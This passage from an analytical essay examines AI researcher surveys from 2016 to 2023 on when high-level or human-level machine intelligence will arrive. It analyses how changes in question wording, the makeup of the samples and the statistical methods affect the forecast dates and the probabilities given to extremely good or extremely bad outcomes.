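This is only weak evidence about the researchers from 2019. The AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 90% of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Even in the "late" group, most people gave dates decades before 2060, so the comparison can't show how well someone who expected a 40-year wait would have predicted 2025.

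## Comparison with the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023 with the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. The 2019 forecast from the new sample was therefore made between surveys that used this stricter definition.

| Survey | Respondents | Wording | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | High-level | 2061 as first published, 2058 by the 2019 method |
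| 2019, new sample | 289 | Human-level | 2060 |
| 2019, recontacted group | 49 | High-level | 2076 |
| 2022 | 738 | High-level | 2059, given as 2060 in later work |
| 2023 | 2,778 | High-level | 2047 |

The AI Impacts counts cover everyone who took part, and fewer people answered this particular question (1,714 in 2023).

The 2016 survey has two forecast dates because Zhang and colleagues reanalysed it. The original method of combining forecasts gives 2061, while the median method used in 2019 gives 2058 from the same answers. The 2019 survey's date of 2060 is best compared with 2058, since both come from the median method.

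AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives a wait of 36.6 years, or a date of 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives 2060 for the same survey, although it also puts the wait at 37 years. The paper doesn't explain the extra year. Counting the 37 years from 2023 instead of 2022 would produce it, and a small change in data cleaning might too.

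The drop to 2047 is much larger than either discrepancy, and the definition can't explain it because the definition hadn't changed. AI Impacts did widen the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. The drop probably happened because researchers changed their minds during an eventful year that included the launch of ChatGPT. It also appears in both versions of the question. In 2023, the fixed-years question gave a wait of 34 years and the fixed-probabilities question gave 17, both shorter than the combined 37 years from 2022.

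An October 2025 *FAQ* on the AI Impacts site by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, lists a newer survey from 2024 with "results coming soon". The 2047 forecast is now three years old, and researchers may well give an earlier date today.

### The claim that opinion was stable

Zhang and colleagues write that the lack of a significant difference between 2058 and 2060 "shows stability in forecasts about high or human-level machine intelligence over time". That conclusion needs four premises:

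- Researchers in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% date of 2058.
- Researchers in 2019 gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% date of 2060.
- The two groups of researchers were alike.
- The new definition had little effect on the answers.

The two dates accurately describe what respondents answered. The forecasts are close throughout, with the 2019 curve one to three years later at every probability level from 10% to 90%. To test the difference, the team shuffled respondents at random between the surveys, and about 60% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.597). The test therefore found no evidence of a difference, but it does not show that there was none.

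The 2016 and 2019 respondents were fairly similar, since both groups had published at the same two conferences, but the share who had taken their first degree in Asia rose from roughly a quarter to 39%. Based on the 2019 survey's imprecise estimate of the regional gap in forecasts, that change would shorten the typical predicted wait for human-level machine intelligence by about 6%, or two to three years.

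The paper contains no direct evidence that the definition had little effect on dates. Most clauses of the 2019 definition made the milestone easier to meet, so if researchers' expectations hadn't changed and they took the wording into account, the date should have been earlier. Instead, it was two years later. Either respondents barely reacted to the wording, or they had come to expect slower progress and the easier definition partly offset the resulting delay.

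Only the old question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Omitting it would make forecasts later, which would counter the effect of the easier bar. Suppose researchers saw a 10% chance of a disruption that would rule out machine intelligence for the whole period. Without the assumption, their forecast would reach 50% only when the forecast with it reached 55.6%, because 0.9 × 55.6% is 50%. On the 2016 curve that happens around 2062, four years after the 50% date. A 20% chance of disruption would add about nine years. The missing assumption could therefore offset a modest effect of the easier bar, but it could offset an effect of decades only if researchers thought disruption very likely.

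### The people who answered twice

The recontacted group saw the old wording both times, so its answers should show whether expectations had moved later. Its 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with 49 people this shift wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10), and it appeared in only one half of the group.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-years question (22 people): probability within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
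| Probability within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Probability within 40 years | 22% | 10% |
| Fixed-probabilities question (27 people): years until 10% | 17 | 20 |
| Years until 50% | 47 | 40 |
| Years until 90% | 97 | 100 |

People who got the fixed-years question became much more doubtful (p = 0.0257). Those who got the fixed-probabilities question hardly changed (p = 0.86), and their median date for a 50% chance moved slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059. If researchers in general had grown more cautious, both groups should have become more doubtful. The fixed-years result is also borderline, because its p-value just misses the 0.025 threshold that Holm's correction sets for the smaller of two p-values.

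The fixed-years answers also have a disproportionate effect on the 50% date. The median respondent in that half never gave a probability near 50%, so the date depends on extending a curve far past the last answer. For example, a gamma curve with shape 2 that passes through 22% at 40 years reaches 50% after about 76 years, while one that passes through 10% at 40 years takes about 126 years.

### Twelve years for the definition?

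It is tempting to use the recontacted group to work out what the new definition did. Under constant wording, the date moved 14 years later. Under changed wording, it moved two years later:

(2076 − 2062) − (2060 − 2058) = 14 − 2 = 12

On this reasoning, respondents in the new sample would have predicted 2072 under the old definition. They predicted 2060 under the easier one, so the change in definition made the predicted date 12 years earlier.

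This is an illustration and shouldn't be quoted as an estimate. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as the slightly later dates the recontacted people gave in 2016, but it assumes that both populations would have changed their minds by the same amount, which there is little reason to expect. The recontacted people had all been publishing since at least 2015 and few had studied in Asia, while the new sample included many doctoral students and many people educated in Asia. Assigning the wordings at random would have dealt with such differences.

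The 14-year shift is also too uncertain for this calculation. Among the half of respondents who got the fixed-probabilities question, the median date moved about four years earlier, so the same subtraction gives −4 − 2 = −6. That would mean the easier definition delayed the date by six years, which makes little sense.

The later surveys give a further reason to doubt the 12 years. Under the old wording, the 50% date was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 or 2060 in 2022. If researchers' expectations had moved 14 years later by 2019, they must have moved earlier by about as much in the next three years. That is possible, since language models improved a lot in that time. But stable expectations would explain the similar dates in 2016 and 2022 just as well, without two large changes in opposite directions. The dates are therefore weak evidence that researchers' expectations were fairly stable and that the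 new definition made little difference.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts' question about full automation of labor is much stronger evidence that wording can shift a forecast by decades. An occupation counts as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...", and full automation of labor arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". As with high-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore any advantage of simply being human and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

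Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date for full automation of labor was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. As in 2016, these dates are far later than those for high-level machine intelligence, by 104 and 69 years, although the dates for the two milestones should roughly agree.

AI Impacts assigned its questions about high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor to respondents at random, whereas the two definitions in 2019 were not randomly assigned. The gap between the forecasts also appears in the raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median time until a 50% chance was 20 years for high-level machine intelligence and 70 years for full automation of labor. The median probabilities within 20 years were 30% and 2%, respectively.

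The questions leading up to the forecasts also differed. Before the question about full automation of labor, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues mention this sequence as a possible cause of the gap but don't know what explains it.

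They also point out that only the question about high-level machine intelligence assumed undisrupted science. This difference can't plausibly explain the whole gap. The 2023 forecast gives high-level machine intelligence an 80% chance of arriving by 2110. For the assumption alone to move the 50% date to 2110, researchers would have to see a 37.5% chance that disruption stops machines from reaching that level (0.625 × 80% = 50%).

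Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two ways of asking the same thing. He combines the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073 for the 2023 survey. He does this partly because readers otherwise pick the date they like. Of seven papers he found that cited either date, six gave only the earlier one, for tasks. A combined figure is fairer as a headline, but it is a compromise between two sets of answers that are decades apart, so it doesn't show that researchers agree on a date.

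The gap matters for the 2019 survey mostly because the much later date belongs to a target that should arrive at about the same time as the other. Respondents seem to have reacted to what the question brought to mind rather than working out what the definition requires. If so, wording can have a huge effect even though lowering the threshold has almost none. Both the 2016 and 2019 definitions describe machines doing tasks, and this similarity may have mattered more than the difference between "every task" and "more than 90%".

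The 25-year gap between the forecasts for 90% and 99% of tasks in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues seems to contradict this. But their respondents could compare the two percentages, while each researcher in the 2019 survey saw only one definition.

### Whether the surveys are comparable

AI Impacts judged in 2022 that much of the 2019 data is "not directly comparable" to its own, because the 2019 team had reworded many questions and small changes in wording had produced large effects before. This is a better reading than the claim of stability, because without knowing how the rewording affected the answers, we can't tell from the two matching dates whether the researchers' opinions also matched.

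In 2022, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them longer questionnaires, which included some questions from 2019. Its report on the 2022 survey doesn't give results for this group. Asking the same people about both definitions would be far more informative than any comparison between the surveys so far, though researchers would need to vary the order of the questions.

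Critics have also objected to AI Impacts' own surveys, mostly to the results on extinction risk. A common objection is that the response rate was low, at 15% in 2023. Grace replies by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. She also argues that few people quit because of the questions, since 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

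People who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, and they were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a date slightly before 2047.

Grace largely agrees with the critics that answers are sensitive to wording. She lists inconsistent answers across different versions of a question among the surveys' most serious weaknesses and recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. Her team tested the questions by asking people to explain aloud what they thought each one meant. But these testers probably read the definitions more closely than the respondents did, who spent a median of about 16 minutes on the whole 2023 survey.

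The best defence of the AI Impacts surveys is that their questions have stayed almost identical. Even if a wording makes every forecast date 20 years too late, the change between two surveys can still be informative. The 2019 team gave up this advantage for its new sample so that it could use a more precise definition.

### How good or bad the outcome would be

The surveys also asked what machine intelligence would mean for humanity in the long run, assuming it arrives. Respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of "extremely bad". The 2019 figures combine the new sample and the recontacted group.

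| Survey | Extremely good (median) | Extremely bad (median) | Extremely bad (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 5% | 9% |
| 2019 | 20% | 2% | 7% |
| 2022 | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 10% | 5% | 9% |

The median chance of an extremely bad outcome fell only in 2019, the one year when most respondents saw the human-level definition. The wording plausibly contributed, because machines that do 90% of tasks sound less threatening than machines that outdo people at everything. However, the mean fell less, and a median this low can move from 5% to 2% when a fairly small number of people choose a different round number.

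Zhang and colleagues tested whether the definition affected people's answers. They scored outcomes from 2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad and calculated each person's expected score. The average was 0.63 among people who saw the human-level definition and 0.48 among those who saw the high-level one. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.136), so they pooled the two groups.

That result doesn't show that the definitions are interchangeable. The gap of 0.15 is larger than the 0.09 change in the average between the 2016 and 2019 surveys. Given the standard error, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.35. The test also compares overall scores, so it doesn't show whether the definition lowered the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome.

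The people who answered in both years saw the old wording each time, and their average score was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019. Only the people who saw the new wording were more optimistic. This makes it somewhat more likely that the definition affected the answers, although the two groups also consisted of different people.

AI Impacts notes that the 2% figure comes from a "similar but non-identical question". Grace and colleagues leave out this caveat when they list the 2019 medians alongside results from other surveys. A reader of their paper would assume that the 2% and the 5% refer to the same kind of machine.
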